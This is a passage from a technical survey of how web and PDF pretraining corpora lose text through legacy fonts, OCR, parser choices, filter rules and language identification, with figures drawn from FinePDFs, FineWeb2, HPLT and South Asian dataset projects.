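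A program can turn `jkpo;` back into Tamil if it can identify the font and has the conversion table for that particular font. *Adapting the Tesseract Open-Source OCR Engine for Tamil and Sinhala Legacy Fonts* (Vasantharajan, Tharmalingam and Thayasiyam, 2021) found that government PDFs generally don't include the legacy fonts they use, so anyone converting them has to search font collections for the right ones, some of which nobody maintains any more. The Sri Lankan government's 2017 gazette alone uses more than 20 such fonts.

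Other fonts use Unicode's Private-Use Area, a set of code numbers with no officially assigned characters. Benton and Kirov (2026), in *Private-Use Area Characters in the Wild*, point out that text in these characters loses its meaning when separated from its font. They found millions of paragraphs containing such characters in large web corpora. These are a small share of all paragraphs, but the characters can indicate that a text is in an under-represented language.

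### Teams that turned to OCR

Three research teams working on South Asian languages found that the PDFs they needed had unusable text layers. All three rendered the pages as images and ran OCR on them. OCR reads the shapes on the page instead of using the character map, and those shapes are correct even when the stored codes are wrong.

*Samanantar* (Ramesh, Doddapaneni et al., 2021) collected matching sentences in English and 11 Indian languages to train translation systems. Its sources included PDFs of Tamil Nadu government documents and of speeches from the parliament of Bangladesh and the legislative assemblies of West Bengal, Andhra Pradesh and Telangana. Most of these PDFs were scans or used proprietary encodings, and standard parsers could not extract the text, so the team used Google's commercial OCR service. They then kept a sentence only if a multilingual language model rated its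 meaning close enough to that of a sentence in the English version of the same document. This step was meant to find translations, but it probably also removed sentences that the OCR had badly damaged.

Vasantharajan and colleagues needed Tamil and Sinhala text from Sri Lankan government documents. The free OCR program Tesseract had been trained on only a few fonts in these languages, so they trained it further on 10 Tamil and 10 Sinhala legacy fonts, with 250 pages of images for each. On test images, the share of wrong characters fell from 6.0% to 2.6% for Tamil and from 7.6% to 4.7% for Sinhala. The share of wrong words was much higher because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. It fell from 39.7% to 20.6% for Tamil and from 35.0% to 26.6% for Sinhala, but was still 31.6% for the Tamil font Baamini. The test images contained about 750 characters per font, and pages of an old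 gazette may well be harder to read. The team used the improved program to build a corpus with between 169,000 and 185,000 sentences in each of Tamil, Sinhala and English.

Bhogale, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of Mining Audio and Text Pairs from Public Data*, wanted to train speech recognition systems on the archives of All India Radio, which hold audio and PDF transcripts of news bulletins in 12 languages. Most of the transcripts used proprietary encodings, so standard parsers did not work well. OCR also made many errors, such as running words together in one Marathi transcript because the spaces were narrow.

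Unlike the other two teams, they could compare the extracted text with a recording. They ran speech recognition on the audio, aligned its output with the OCR text, and kept the sentences where the two matched closely enough. This left 6,457 of about 9,700 hours at their standard threshold and 3,239 hours at a stricter one. OCR errors account for only some of the missing hours, which also include music, announcements that were not in the transcripts, and speech recognition mistakes.

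OCR also fails on some documents. *MILPaC* (2023), a collection of Indian legal texts for testing translation, left out some laws because OCR programs had trouble reading their old Bengali typefaces. *From Zero to OCR* (2026) describes a Kashmiri OCR system built from a body of text and four fonts. It remains weakest on printed and historical documents.

Dataset builders also have to decide which PDFs need OCR. The software written for *Krutrim LLM* (2024), a model for Indian languages, checks whether a PDF contains images and, if it does, detects the script and runs Tesseract with the matching language setting. A legacy-font PDF without images would presumably go to ordinary text extraction and come out as strings like `jkpo;`.

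### Three parsing strategies

Corpus builders now either read the PDF's text layer, combine that layer with a model of the page layout, or have a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) transcribe an image of the page. The speeds below come from Hugging Face.

Text-layer parsers such as PyMuPDF process more than 10 pages a second on one processor core. They infer structure with simple rules, such as treating large type as a heading. They return nothing for scans and do badly on complex layouts, tables and mathematics, as the worksheet shows.

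Layout pipelines such as Docling and MinerU run a small model that marks the blocks on a page, such as paragraphs, tables and captions. They then assign the characters in the text layer to these blocks and may use special tools for tables. This takes more than a second per page on one core, and the output can still have the wrong reading order or split words. Hugging Face used Docling to find the blocks but simpler rules to rebuild the tables, and many of the rebuilt tables had misaligned columns or missing headers.

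A layout model also doesn't fix a bad character map. It may correctly identify a paragraph in Baamini, but the characters still come from the text layer, so the result is `jkpo;` unless the pipeline switches to OCR.

According to Hugging Face, vision-language models such as RolmOCR handle reading order, tables and formulas best of the three methods. They don't depend on the text layer, so legacy fonts and missing character maps are a problem only if the model cannot read the script. They process about five pages a second on an expensive graphics processor.

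Vision-language models used for OCR typically fail by inventing text. Hugging Face found that on blank or mostly graphical pages, RolmOCR sometimes wrote fluent paragraphs unrelated to the page. It produced three paragraphs about networks as a metaphor for modern society from a page that contained only decorative handwriting. The team noticed the problem while reading samples and estimated that it affected about 0.1% of pages. The invented passages always began with "The", so the team could search for pages that started this way, have a second model check whether they were really blank, and delete the false text.

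The 0.1% covers only this pattern. Hugging Face also warns that such models can make up names or tables in ways that are hard to detect, and a wrong number in an otherwise correct table would have no telltale first word. In this way, a vision-language model can do more harm than a text-layer parser. Quality filters have a fair chance of catching a page of `jkpo;`, but nothing about a well-written paragraph or a tidy table would trigger them, even if its contents are made up.

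### How much PDF text is affected

These cases show that PDF extraction can fail in all the ways described above, but not how often it does. The three South Asian teams reported problems with the particular government and broadcasting documents they needed, so their statement that "most" of their files had scans or proprietary encodings applies only to those sources.

Some PDFs have no text layer. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) analysed 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl and found that 8.1% yielded no text without OCR. Hugging Face's team labelled a sample by hand and judged that OCR was needed for 144 of the 1,388 files that Common Crawl had stored whole (10%) and 83 of the 232 that it had cut short (36%). About a tenth of the files in Hugging Face's collection had originally been cut short, so roughly 13% of the whole collection needed OCR if the labelled files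 were typical.

Hugging Face sent 368.8 million of its 1.29 billion files, or 29%, to OCR. That probably overstates the share of unreadable PDFs, because the team set its classifier to catch as many of them as its computing budget allowed, which meant including some files that didn't need OCR.

The 8.1% leaves out garbled text, because a document in a legacy font still yields plenty of "words" and so counts as a success. Digital Corpora's *CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED Metadata* describes data that could help fill this gap. For each PDF that Foppiano analysed, the data include the percentage of characters without a Unicode mapping and the share of words outside the 20,000 most common in the detected language.

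The percentage of unmapped characters would reveal missing maps but not legacy fonts, since `jkpo;` maps to valid Latin characters. The vocabulary measure should detect both, but it needs a high cutoff, because the median for English documents was 45% in Apache Tika's 2018 comparison, which used a similar measure. A newer count could draw on the 14.1 million PDF addresses that Doubrov (2025), in *Tagged PDF in the Wild*, found in a single 2025 crawl.

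The share of files is also a poor measure of the share of text, because a few PDFs are very long. Foppiano found that 3% of the documents with text held half of all the words. Nobody can weight scans by word count before running OCR on them.

The losses may also differ between countries. In a random sample of about 3 million addresses from the 2021 crawl, Allison found 100 PDFs among the 12,334 addresses hosted in India, or 0.8%, compared with 0.26% in the whole sample. The numbers are small, and the country that hosts a file is only a rough guide to its language. But if the difference is real, poor PDF extraction loses a larger share of India's web than of the average country's.

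## What corpus builders report about files, tables and symbols

Corpus builders publish figures for some of these losses, mostly the ones that created extra work for them. The fullest account is Hugging Face's write-up of FinePDFs, a corpus released in September 2025. The write-up is dated January 6, 2025, but it must be from 2026, because it cites the Olmo 3 paper from December 2025 and the PDF Association lists it under January 6, 2026.

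### Files that Common Crawl cut short

*Content is truncated* explains that Common Crawl limits the size of each download because some addresses, such as radio streams, send data without end. The old limit of 1 MiB affected few web pages but many PDFs, which carry fonts and images along with their text. In one crawl from early 2023, 25.6% of PDFs were incomplete, compared with about 2% of HTML files.

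When a web page is truncated, the text before the cut can still be extracted. One row of the boiling-point table takes about 35 characters of HTML, so about 30,000 such rows fit into 1 MiB, and only huge tables or pages with a lot of code lose their ends. Truncation does more damage to a PDF, because the index that programs use to find its pages is normally at the end of the file.

Raising the limit to 5 MiB cut the share of incomplete PDFs from 25.7% in February 2025 to 6.8% in March, and the share of incomplete HTML files from 2.2% to 0.04% (Nagel and Vaughan, 2025, *March 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*). FinePDFs did not benefit, because its crawls run from 2013 to February 2025.

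Hugging Face therefore tried to download the incomplete PDFs again from their original addresses. Of 303 million addresses, 162 million returned a file, and 137 million of those were usable PDFs. The 166 million PDFs it could not recover make up about a tenth of all the PDFs it had found in the crawls. Dead links were much more common in the older crawls, so older documents were more likely to be lost. The recovered files averaged about 6 MB, so many of them would exceed even the new limit.

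The number of lost files is a poor measure of how much text was lost, because a large file may be a textbook or a short brochure full of photographs. Common Crawl's index did not flag incomplete files before November 2019, so their count is also uncertain for older crawls. For those crawls, the team treated any file of exactly 1 MB as cut off, which misses downloads that ended early because the connection failed.

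### How much text the PDFs added

PDFs make up only about 0.6% of the files in recent crawls, yet the PDF corpus FinePDFs contains 2.92 trillion tokens. FineWeb, built from the web pages of 96 crawls, has 15 trillion. The median document in FinePDFs has about 5,300 characters, roughly twice the median in the web corpora Hugging Face compared.

FineWeb is almost entirely English, while FinePDFs covers 1,733 combinations of language and script, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The English part of FinePDFs has 1.19 trillion tokens, which is 8% of FineWeb's size.

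Even that comparison probably understates the PDFs' contribution. Hugging Face removed duplicate PDFs across all crawls, but Penedo and colleagues (2024) removed duplicate web pages only within each crawl, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in FineWeb many times. When they tried removing duplicates across all crawls, 4 trillion tokens of web text remained, and the English PDFs would equal 30% of that. This figure is also rough, because the web text passed stricter quality filters than the PDFs.

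### Sending scans to the right parser

Hugging Face could not afford to run the vision-language model RolmOCR on every PDF, so the team trained a classifier to pick out the files that needed OCR and sent the rest to Docling. The classifier uses features of the whole file and of eight random pages.

The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.71, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged files that need OCR with the share of files needing OCR that get flagged. If both shares were 0.71, the classifier would miss 29% of the files that need OCR. The estimate is shaky because the team tested on a fifth of its labelled files, and probably no more than about 45 of those needed OCR.

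According to Hugging Face's dataset card, every PDF that Common Crawl had cut short bypassed the classifier and went straight to OCR. These files account for about 131 million of the 369 million sent to OCR. The classifier flagged the other 238 million, which are 21% of the files that Common Crawl had stored whole. That is about twice the 10% that needed OCR in the hand-labelled sample. If that sample was typical, at least half of the flagged files had a usable text layer, because the classifier was tuned to miss few scans.

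A scan that the classifier misses goes to Docling, with one of three results:

- If the scan has no text layer, Docling finds nothing, and the document drops out.
- If someone once ran an older OCR program on it, Docling copies that program's output, errors included.
- If only the cover sheet was typed, Docling returns the cover sheet, and the document counts as a success however many scanned pages follow.

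A similar loss affects a typed report with a scanned appendix, because the classifier chooses one parser for the whole file. Hugging Face counted failures in 1% of the documents sent to Docling and 14% of those sent to RolmOCR. The Docling figure doesn't include partial losses like the cover sheet.

RolmOCR had its own trouble with dense pages. Each page image could use up to 2,048 of the roughly 8,100 tokens available, which left about 6,000 for the transcription. That is enough for a page of prose, but a page packed with small numbers could exceed it, and the team deleted pages that hit the limit. It also deleted pages where the model seemed stuck repeating the same text, and a table with hundreds of zeros might look like that kind of repetition.

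RolmOCR invented passages on blank pages, which made up about 0.1% of all pages. It produced usable output for 318 million documents, so even if each had a single page, there would have been more than 300,000 invented pages before the clean-up. *olmOCR* (2025) reports a similar problem with GPT-4o mini, which its developers chose not to use for transcribing their training pages because it "produced too many hallucinations". Hugging Face expects more invented, misspelled or missing text in languages for which RolmOCR had little training data, but gives no error rate for them.

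### Tables and charts in FinePDFs

According to the dataset card, tables may be "completely missing" from documents that went through Docling, and the parser does particularly badly on code and complex equations. One damaged document displayed on the card is a school sports association's list of who organised each sport in each year, starting in 1912. In the extracted text, the years come first, one per line, then the names of the sports, two of them fused into "Water PoloVolleyball". A table of the organisers' names follows, but nothing connects a name to a year or a sport.

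Hugging Face cleaned up the most badly broken tables and kept the rest, although deleting all tables had scored better in a training test. Docling had extracted axis labels and stray numbers from charts as text, and the team discarded any such fragment if 80% or fewer of its characters were letters. For example, an axis extracted as "0 20 40 60 80 100 Temperature (°C)" would be discarded because only 35% of its characters are letters.

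Another clean-up step removed lines that recur at the top or bottom of many pages, such as running headers. Long printed tables often repeat their column headings at the top of every page, so this step may have removed the headings and kept the rows.

The closest thing to an estimate of the overall damage comes from a classifier that Hugging Face trained to rate extraction quality from 0 (garbage) to 3 (clean). Keeping only documents that scored at least 2.5 would have removed 64% of the data. However, the classifier uses only the extracted text, so a table that was dropped without leaving any sign in the text doesn't lower the score.

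A different classifier removed spam from the English documents. It scored them from 0 to 5, and the team deleted the 14% that scored below 1. The scoring instructions assign exactly 1 to "basic data tables without explanation", so a table with no surrounding prose could be deleted if its score came out slightly too low.

Removing duplicates, by contrast, left some tabular data in place. Hugging Face found hundreds of thousands of horse-racing records from one website in the finished corpus. The team had expected near-duplicate removal to catch them, and thinks they survived because the changing names and detailed race descriptions made the files different enough.

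### Pages without a language

Language identification software relies on typical letter sequences, and a page of numbers or formulas has few of them. Hugging Face found that the software it used, GlotLID, performed poorly on pages with tables or many symbols. The team left tables out of the text it gave GlotLID and labelled symbol-heavy pages "unknown".

An "unknown" page stays in its document if the other pages establish a language. If no language scores high enough, the whole document becomes "unknown". The "unknown" group has 17.1 million documents and 47.7 billion tokens, and is larger than the Dutch part of the corpus. It mixes documents full of symbols with documents in languages that the software couldn't recognise reliably, so its size doesn't measure how many there are of either kind.

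The documents in this group are not deleted, but they are easy to leave out. *EngGPT2* (2026), for instance, used only the Italian part of FinePDFs for training. That part would not include an Italian statistical yearbook whose language GlotLID could not identify.

To handle mixed-language documents, Hugging Face suggests that users who want a single language keep only documents with more than half their pages in that language. This can cause a further loss because pages labelled "unknown" count against a document. The rule would discard an American design patent shown on the card, which has two pages labelled English and six labelled "unknown" but contains no other language.

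The software probably labeled some documents as small languages when it could not identify their language. The card lists 1.75 million documents in Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, but only 1.46 million in Arabic. This is inconsistent with the write-up, according to which the team removed the Dagbani label because it could not find a reliable cutoff for it.

### Filter rules applied to a row and a formula

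Web corpora rely more on fixed rules about characters and lines. The two lines below show how these rules affect ordinary tables and mathematics. The first is the row for water in the school's worksheet, here posted on a web page. The second, in LaTeX, states that the average of two positive numbers lies between them:

```
Water 100 93
$0 < a < \frac{a+b}{2} < b$
```

The rules come from C4 and FineWeb, which contain only text, and mOSCAR, which has text and images in 163 languages. Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues (2024) built mOSCAR from three crawls. mOSCAR's rules apply to text nodes, the pieces of text that the program takes from individual HTML elements, such as a paragraph or heading.

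| Rule | Corpus | Table row | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete lines that don't end in punctuation | C4 | Deleted | Deleted |
| Delete documents that contain `{` | C4, FineWeb | No effect | Whole document deleted |
| Delete documents in which at least 67% of lines have fewer than 30 characters | FineWeb | Counts against the document (12 characters) | Counts against the document (27 characters) |
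| Delete documents in which at most 12% of lines end in punctuation | FineWeb | Counts against the document | Counts against the document |
| Delete nodes with more than 30% digits | mOSCAR | Deleted (42%) | No effect (7%) |
| Delete nodes with more than 33% non-letters | mOSCAR | Deleted (58%) | Deleted (70%) |
| Delete nodes that contain `{` or `}` | mOSCAR | No effect | Deleted |
| Delete nodes with more than two inequality signs | mOSCAR | No effect | Deleted (three) |

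Counting spaces as non-letters, as the table does, doesn't change any result. The row and the formula would each fail at least two of mOSCAR's rules, so relaxing any one rule would save neither. Most table rows probably never reach these rules, because Futeral and colleagues collect text only from elements that usually hold a page's main content. The rules would still catch a row typed as a paragraph.

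FineWeb's line rules affect tables because tables, like keyword lists, have short lines without final punctuation. To choose the rules, Penedo and colleagues looked for measurable differences between a better version of one old crawl and a worse one full of advertisements and keyword lists. They kept the three rules that most improved small models' benchmark scores. Together, these rules removed about 22% of the tokens.

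The evidence for the rule against curly brackets was weaker, with only a small improvement on one benchmark. The rule removed 2.8% of tokens in one test crawl. If that share was typical, it removed more than 500 billion tokens from FineWeb. Hugging Face later acknowledged that the rule had removed many pages containing code, and gave this as a reason for avoiding such rules in FinePDFs.

mOSCAR's limit on non-letters may also penalise prose in some scripts. Hindi, Khmer and Burmese write many vowels as signs attached to a consonant, and Unicode classes these signs as marks, not letters. In the Khmer word ខ្មែរ, two of the five characters are marks, or 40%. If the program counts marks as non-letters, ordinary sentences in these scripts come close to the limit or exceed it.

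The published counts are consistent with this. mOSCAR's documents average 219 tokens in Hindi and 125 in Khmer, compared with 586 in Urdu and 631 in English. Spoken Hindi and Urdu are very similar, but Urdu's script leaves most short vowels unwritten. Differences between websites, or in how the tokenizer splits each script, could also explain the gap.

### What the published counts leave out

Corpus builders usually report how much each step removed, but not what was removed. Futeral and colleagues found that their rules deleted 55% of text nodes on average. They don't break this down by rule, so the figure combines tables and formulas with the share buttons and advertisements that the rules were meant to catch. They then deleted the 71% of documents that had too little text left. A page that consisted mostly of data would probably be deleted at this step.

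Extraction itself gets even less scrutiny. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* write-up compares two versions of one 2019 crawl after filtering and deduplication. Common Crawl's WET text came to about 254 billion tokens, and text extracted with trafilatura came to about 200 billion. The team attributed much of the difference to boilerplate but did not count how many of the extra tokens came from tables. It also set trafilatura to favour precision, so the program skipped its baseline extractor on pages with very little text.

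*IndicLLMSuite* (2024), which describes a collection of text in Indian languages, reports more, including the number of PDFs removed at each stage. The team ran OCR only on PDFs of 25 to 2,000 pages and removed scans below 300 pixels per inch. It excluded short files because many were glossaries, comics, bills or receipts. Glossaries and bills are largely tables, and the 25-page minimum would also exclude school worksheets. The counts are of files, so they don't show how many tables were removed.

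Outsiders could fill much of this gap for FineWeb, since the WARC files and Hugging Face's processing code are public. They could run the code on a few thousand files and count the table cells and formulas before and after each step. FinePDFs lists the parser used for each document and the language label of each page, so researchers could check a sample against the original PDFs where those are still online.

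## What corpus builders report about languages and scripts

Corpus builders usually lose tables and formulas from pages they otherwise keep, but they more often lose text in a minority script a whole page at a time. This can happen at any of several steps after the crawler has stored the page, the earliest being a decision not to extract it.

### From English only to 1,868 language and script pairs

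*The Pile* (Gao et al., 2021) kept only the Common Crawl pages in which English was the most common language. Gao and colleagues found that jusText failed on Chinese and Japanese, that many of its built-in constants suited English, and that its results were worse in the other languages it supports. Because jusText has to know a page's language in advance, they ran a language detector on the raw HTML and discarded the other pages before extraction, which roughly halved the computing. As a result, the Khmer and Amharic pages in their share of Common Crawl never reached an extractor.

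A European research project, High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT), has since built much broader corpora. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert et al., 2025) describes the second version, which has 8 trillion tokens in 193 language varieties. About four fifths of the raw data came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps its own web crawls, and the rest came from Common Crawl.

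The team extracted the text with trafilatura and turned tables off for all languages. It didn't use trafilatura's baseline extractor, because that extractor left in most of the boilerplate, and it "preferred sacrificing some documents". The paper doesn't report how many documents were lost this way or in which languages. The comparisons with readability and jusText seem to have stayed on, because the team left the option that disables them at "false".

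A later filter in HPLT v2 drops documents that average fewer than five words per segment. Chinese, Japanese and Korean have a separate limit of ten characters, but the paper mentions no exception for Thai, Khmer, Lao or Burmese. If the filter splits text at spaces, as the paper's token count does, a Khmer sentence may count as only one or two words, and the filter could drop an ordinary Khmer article.

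Burchell and colleagues suspect a bias of this kind in the translated sentence pairs they drew from the corpus. Finnish has more than 29 million pairs with English, while Sinhala has about 273,000, the fewest of the 50 languages. They attribute the Finnish total to the pipeline's bias towards European languages. They also attribute the low yields of non-European languages in non-Latin scripts to poor support for sentence splitting and tokenization.

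Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025) report in *HPLT 3.0* that the next version has 30 trillion tokens, a little under half of them in languages other than English. They retuned trafilatura's settings, again prioritizing clean output over the amount of text recovered.

*FineWeb2* covers far more languages, with 1,868 language-script pairs. Its builders adapted most of the later steps to each language, starting with how text is split into words. They used existing word splitters for Khmer, Lao, Thai, Tibetan and Burmese. For a language without its own splitter, they used one from a related language in the same script or, if there was none, from the largest language that uses the script.

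Word splitting matters because several filters count words, and one drops documents with fewer than 50. If the school in Phnom Penh published its 120-word paragraph in Khmer with five spaces, a program that splits at spaces would count six words, and the filter would drop the page. A Khmer word splitter would count about 120 words, so the page would pass.

The builders reused FineWeb's extracted text without adapting extraction in this way, and their experiments with small models tested only the steps after extraction. The Khmer-specific rules ran later, so they could not recover any Khmer text that the extractor had dropped.

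### How steeply the totals fall

*FineWeb2* gives document and word counts for its 80 largest language-script pairs. The table shows the largest language in each of ten scripts. English is missing because the corpus excludes it.

| Script | Largest language | Documents (millions) | Words (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyrillic | Russian | 699.1 | 588.6 |
| Latin | German | 496.0 | 262.3 |
| Thai | Thai | 35.9 | 24.7 |
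| Devanagari | Hindi | 22.1 | 11.2 |
| Bengali | Bengali | 15.2 | 6.2 |
| Tamil | Tamil | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Khmer | Khmer | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Burmese | Burmese | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Sinhala | Sinhala | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Ethiopic | Amharic | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Russian has about 1,600 documents for every one in Amharic, and no language written in the Tibetan script is in the top 80. Of the 1,868 language-script pairs, only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 1,320 pairs, more than half of the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia.

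Software assigned all the language labels used for these counts, and some of the counts are implausible. Middle High German, the German of about 1050 to 1500, has 506 million words in the corpus, more than twice as many as Amharic. Surviving medieval texts could hardly contain that many words, so most of them are probably mislabeled later German.

### How software labels a page in a rare language

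Such errors arise with Gilaki, a language of Iran's Caspian coast, because it is written in the Arabic script and is related to Persian, which is far more common online.

A classifier needs examples of Gilaki to learn from. FineWeb2 uses the third version of GlotLID, a classifier that Kargaran and colleagues first released in 2023. It can recognise about 1,900 languages and scripts. In 2024, members of the same group used that version to build GlotCC, a Common Crawl corpus covering more than 1,000 languages. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell et al., 2026) reports that for many of the rarest languages, most of GlotLID's training text is the Bible. A classifier that has seen a language only in scripture will recognise scripture best, so it is more likely to miss a news report or a recipe.

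Even the non-religious examples can mislead, because small Wikipedias often contain articles that editors copied from the English edition and have not yet translated. FineWeb2's builders found about 2 terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, the Ghanaian language that also swelled in FinePDFs, but most of it was English and German. Their stopword filter removed very little of this text because they had compiled the Dagbani stopword list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, and the list contained English words. After they cleaned the Wikipedia text and made a new list, the filter removed more than 99%.

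GlotLID, like most classifiers that run at this scale, represents a text as the sum of learned vectors, one for each word and each short run of characters. A final layer turns the sum into scores for all the labels, which add up to 1. Gilaki and Persian share letters and many words, so a Gilaki page might get the right label with a score of only 0.45, against 0.40 for Persian.

The corpus builder then discards documents whose label scores below a threshold. HPLT v2 sets it at 0.5, so it would lose this page. *FineWeb2* sets each language's threshold at the median score of documents with that label minus one standard deviation, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9. If the Gilaki documents had a median of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold would be 0.4 and *FineWeb2* would keep the page.

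The builders checked this formula in nine languages by training small models on text selected with different thresholds. In Swahili the formula set the threshold at 0.3, which discarded 64% of the documents, and a model trained on the rest still did better than one trained on all of them. In Hindi it set the threshold at 0.68, which removed a little over 20%, but the best scores came from thresholds that removed 5 to 10%. The differences in score were small, so the Hindi result may be partly noise.

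Some languages have no label of their own, so their pages end up under another one. The classifier used for HPLT 3.0 could recognise Serbian only in Cyrillic, although Serbs also write it in Latin letters. Fluent speakers who checked a sample of the documents labelled Bosnian for Oepen and colleagues found that most were Serbian, and an estimated 66 to 75% of the documents are in the wrong language. The check covered 23 languages, none written in a script as rare online as Khmer, Tibetan or Ethiopic.

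Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, call language labels that attract stray text "trash bins". In HPLT 3.0, one of them was the label for Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy. It collected text in Francoprovençal, which had no label of its own. The new version of their classifier has a separate label for text that isn't language at all, such as code and broken encodings. In a test on languages of Italy, however, it was the third most common wrong label for genuine Ligurian text, so some real text is now discarded as noise.

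A language that is the only one to use its script avoids much of this, because a classifier is unlikely to mistake Khmer for Thai, for example. Languages that share a rare script can still be confused. Tibetan and Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, both use the Tibetan script, and Fedorova and colleagues list them among the pairs that their previous classifier often confused.

Standard tests miss many of these errors. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had volunteers, mostly native speakers, label web text line by line in 109 languages. On the languages it covers, GlotLID averaged an F1 score of 68.6 out of 100 on this text, compared with 96.5 on a standard set of professionally translated sentences. Large language models did worse than GlotLID on rare languages. On a sample of several test sets covering 1,351 languages, GPT-5 scored 70.3 and GlotLID scored 90.0.

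### Why false positives swamp a rare language

A classifier with a tiny error rate can still produce a corpus that is mostly wrong. Precision is the share of documents with a label that really are in that language. *FineWeb2* takes its formula for precision on a web crawl from Caswell and colleagues:

precision = (x × recall) / (x × recall + (1 − x) × FPR)

x is the language's share of the crawl, recall is the share of its documents that the classifier finds, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other documents that the classifier wrongly labels as that language.

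Suppose a crawl has 10 billion documents and the language classifier finds 90% of the documents in each language. Suppose also that its false positive rate is 0.006%, GlotLID's average in the combined tests by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues.

| Documents really in the language | Found | Wrongly added | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9 million | about 600,000 | 94% |
| 1 million | 900,000 | about 600,000 | 60% |
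| 100,000 | 90,000 | about 600,000 | 13% |

The number of wrong documents barely changes, because almost the whole crawl is in other languages either way. A balanced test hides the problem: with 1,000 documents in each of 100 languages, the same classifier would find 900 correct documents and add about six wrong ones, for a precision of 99%. According to Fedorova and colleagues, Caswell and colleagues found this gap in a real classifier, which had a median F1 score of 98% on test data but a median precision of only 5% on web text.

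A stricter threshold improves precision but also discards correct documents. If it removed nine tenths of the false positives and half of the true positives in the last row, precision would rise to 43%, and the corpus would keep 45,000 of the 100,000 documents.

Language identification is less reliable for a small language with a close relative in the crawl, as Gilaki has in Persian. Native speakers checked 2,000 documents that FineWeb2's pipeline had labelled Gilaki and found that only 2.1% were, or about 47 wrong documents for every right one. In the example, a language with 100,000 documents would reach that ratio if 0.042% of the documents in other languages were mislabelled as it. If Persian made up 1% of the crawl, mislabelling one Persian page in 24 would be enough.

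### Attempts to recover the rare languages

FineWeb2's builders compiled lists of words that are common in one language and rare in all others. For the languages with the most suspect documents, they kept only documents that contained at least one such word or whose web address pointed to the language. The audit results imply that this cut the 2,000 Gilaki documents to 147 and kept 40 of the 42 that were really Gilaki, raising precision to 27%.

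The method raised precision from 69% to 95% for Bavarian, but from 1.8% to just 4.1% for Moroccan Arabic. *FineWeb2* lists 2.4 million documents in Moroccan Arabic. If the audited precision holds for the finished corpus, only about 98,000 of them are in that language.

For its fourth version, the HPLT project instead keeps a language label only if GlotLID and the project's own classifier agree on it. Fedorova and colleagues found that this rule gave the fewest false positives in their tests but greatly reduced coverage. In the test on languages of Italy, it removed 45% of the Venetian samples. On a set of Twitter accounts in Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian, the two classifiers never agreed, so the rule would have removed every sample. It also excludes any language that only one of the classifiers covers, and the project's own classifier covers 194 languages, about a tenth as many as GlotLID.

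Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Identifying Rare Languages in Common Crawl Data is a Needles-in-a-Haystack Problem* that builders should treat rare languages as a search problem. A normal classifier does as much computation on each English page as on a page in a Creole language, although anyone looking for the Creole knows in advance that nearly all pages are irrelevant. Their pipeline does as little computation as possible on the irrelevant pages and can filter one Common Crawl snapshot in two hours. They used it to build corpora for several French-based Creoles. Searching for one language at a time doesn't change the odds in the table above, so it still needs a very low false positive rate. But this approach makes it practical to write and check rules for a single language, and to repeat the search when the rules improve.

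### Languages left out by design

Some losses result from a stated rule. IndicLLMSuite, a collection of text in Indian languages, left out PDFs in Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri and Sindhi because the OCR service it used did not support them. All seven are among the 22 languages that India's constitution lists for official recognition.

Bodo, Dogri, Konkani and Maithili writers mostly use Devanagari, the script of Hindi, so a service that reads Hindi would presumably recognise most of the letters. The team had no supported setting with which to test whether the output would have been good enough to train on.

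A classifier's list of labels excludes languages in the same way, though less visibly. GlotLID labels pages in scripts it doesn't support as "undetermined", which keeps them from contaminating another language's corpus but also leaves them out of every language's corpus.

### Never online, never crawled or lost afterwards

The published totals don't show how much of the gap between languages is due to processing. Bengali has about ten times as many native speakers as Dutch, but FineWeb2 has 147 million Dutch documents and 15 million Bengali ones, so Dutch has roughly a hundred times as many per native speaker. Fedorova and colleagues name Bengali and Tamil among the languages with suspiciously little text in HPLT for their number of speakers. The totals would look the same whether Bengali speakers write less on the open web, crawlers visit their sites less often, or the software loses more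 of what they write.

In HPLT v2, the Internet Archive supplied less text than Common Crawl overall but more in Chinese, Persian and a few smaller languages. This suggests that a single archive's crawls miss some of the text in certain languages. The evidence is weak because Burchell and colleagues used 3.7 petabytes of data from the Internet Archive and less than a petabyte from Common Crawl, which may hold many of the missing pages in snapshots the team didn't process.

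Losses at extraction are the hardest to see. HPLT and FineWeb2 both extract the text before identifying its language, so a page from which trafilatura gets nothing never receives a language label and can't appear in a table of removals by language. The Pile ran its language detector on the raw HTML, which would have made it possible to count extraction losses by language, but the team passed only English pages to the extractor.

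Losses at the filtering stage are easier to measure. HPLT v2 and FineWeb2 each include versions from before and after the quality filters, so readers can compare the Khmer or Amharic text in the two. But both pre-filter versions appear to leave out documents whose language score was too low, so the comparison would miss that loss.

*FineWeb2* also attributes the large share of Bible text in small corpora both to how little text exists online in many languages and to the classifier's narrow training data, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues used existing classifiers to choose the pages that volunteers saw, so their test set can't separate the two causes either. Some volunteers had few documents to label in their language, perhaps because the web holds few or because the classifiers failed to recognise them.

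A study could separate these causes by starting from websites instead of classifiers. Researchers could list sites known to publish in Tigrinya, for example, which shares the Ethiopic script with Amharic, and look them up in Common Crawl's index to see how many pages the crawler had stored. They could then run the extractor, the language classifier and the filters on those pages and record which step removed each page. The result would hold only for sites the researchers already knew about, but it would give a loss rate for each step in a named language, which none of these corpus reports provides.

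## HTML extractors tested against human annotation

Corpus builders seldom check what their extractors drop, but other researchers have tested the extractors. They mark the main content of a few thousand web pages, run each extractor on the same HTML, and score how closely its output matches the marked text.

### How people mark the main content

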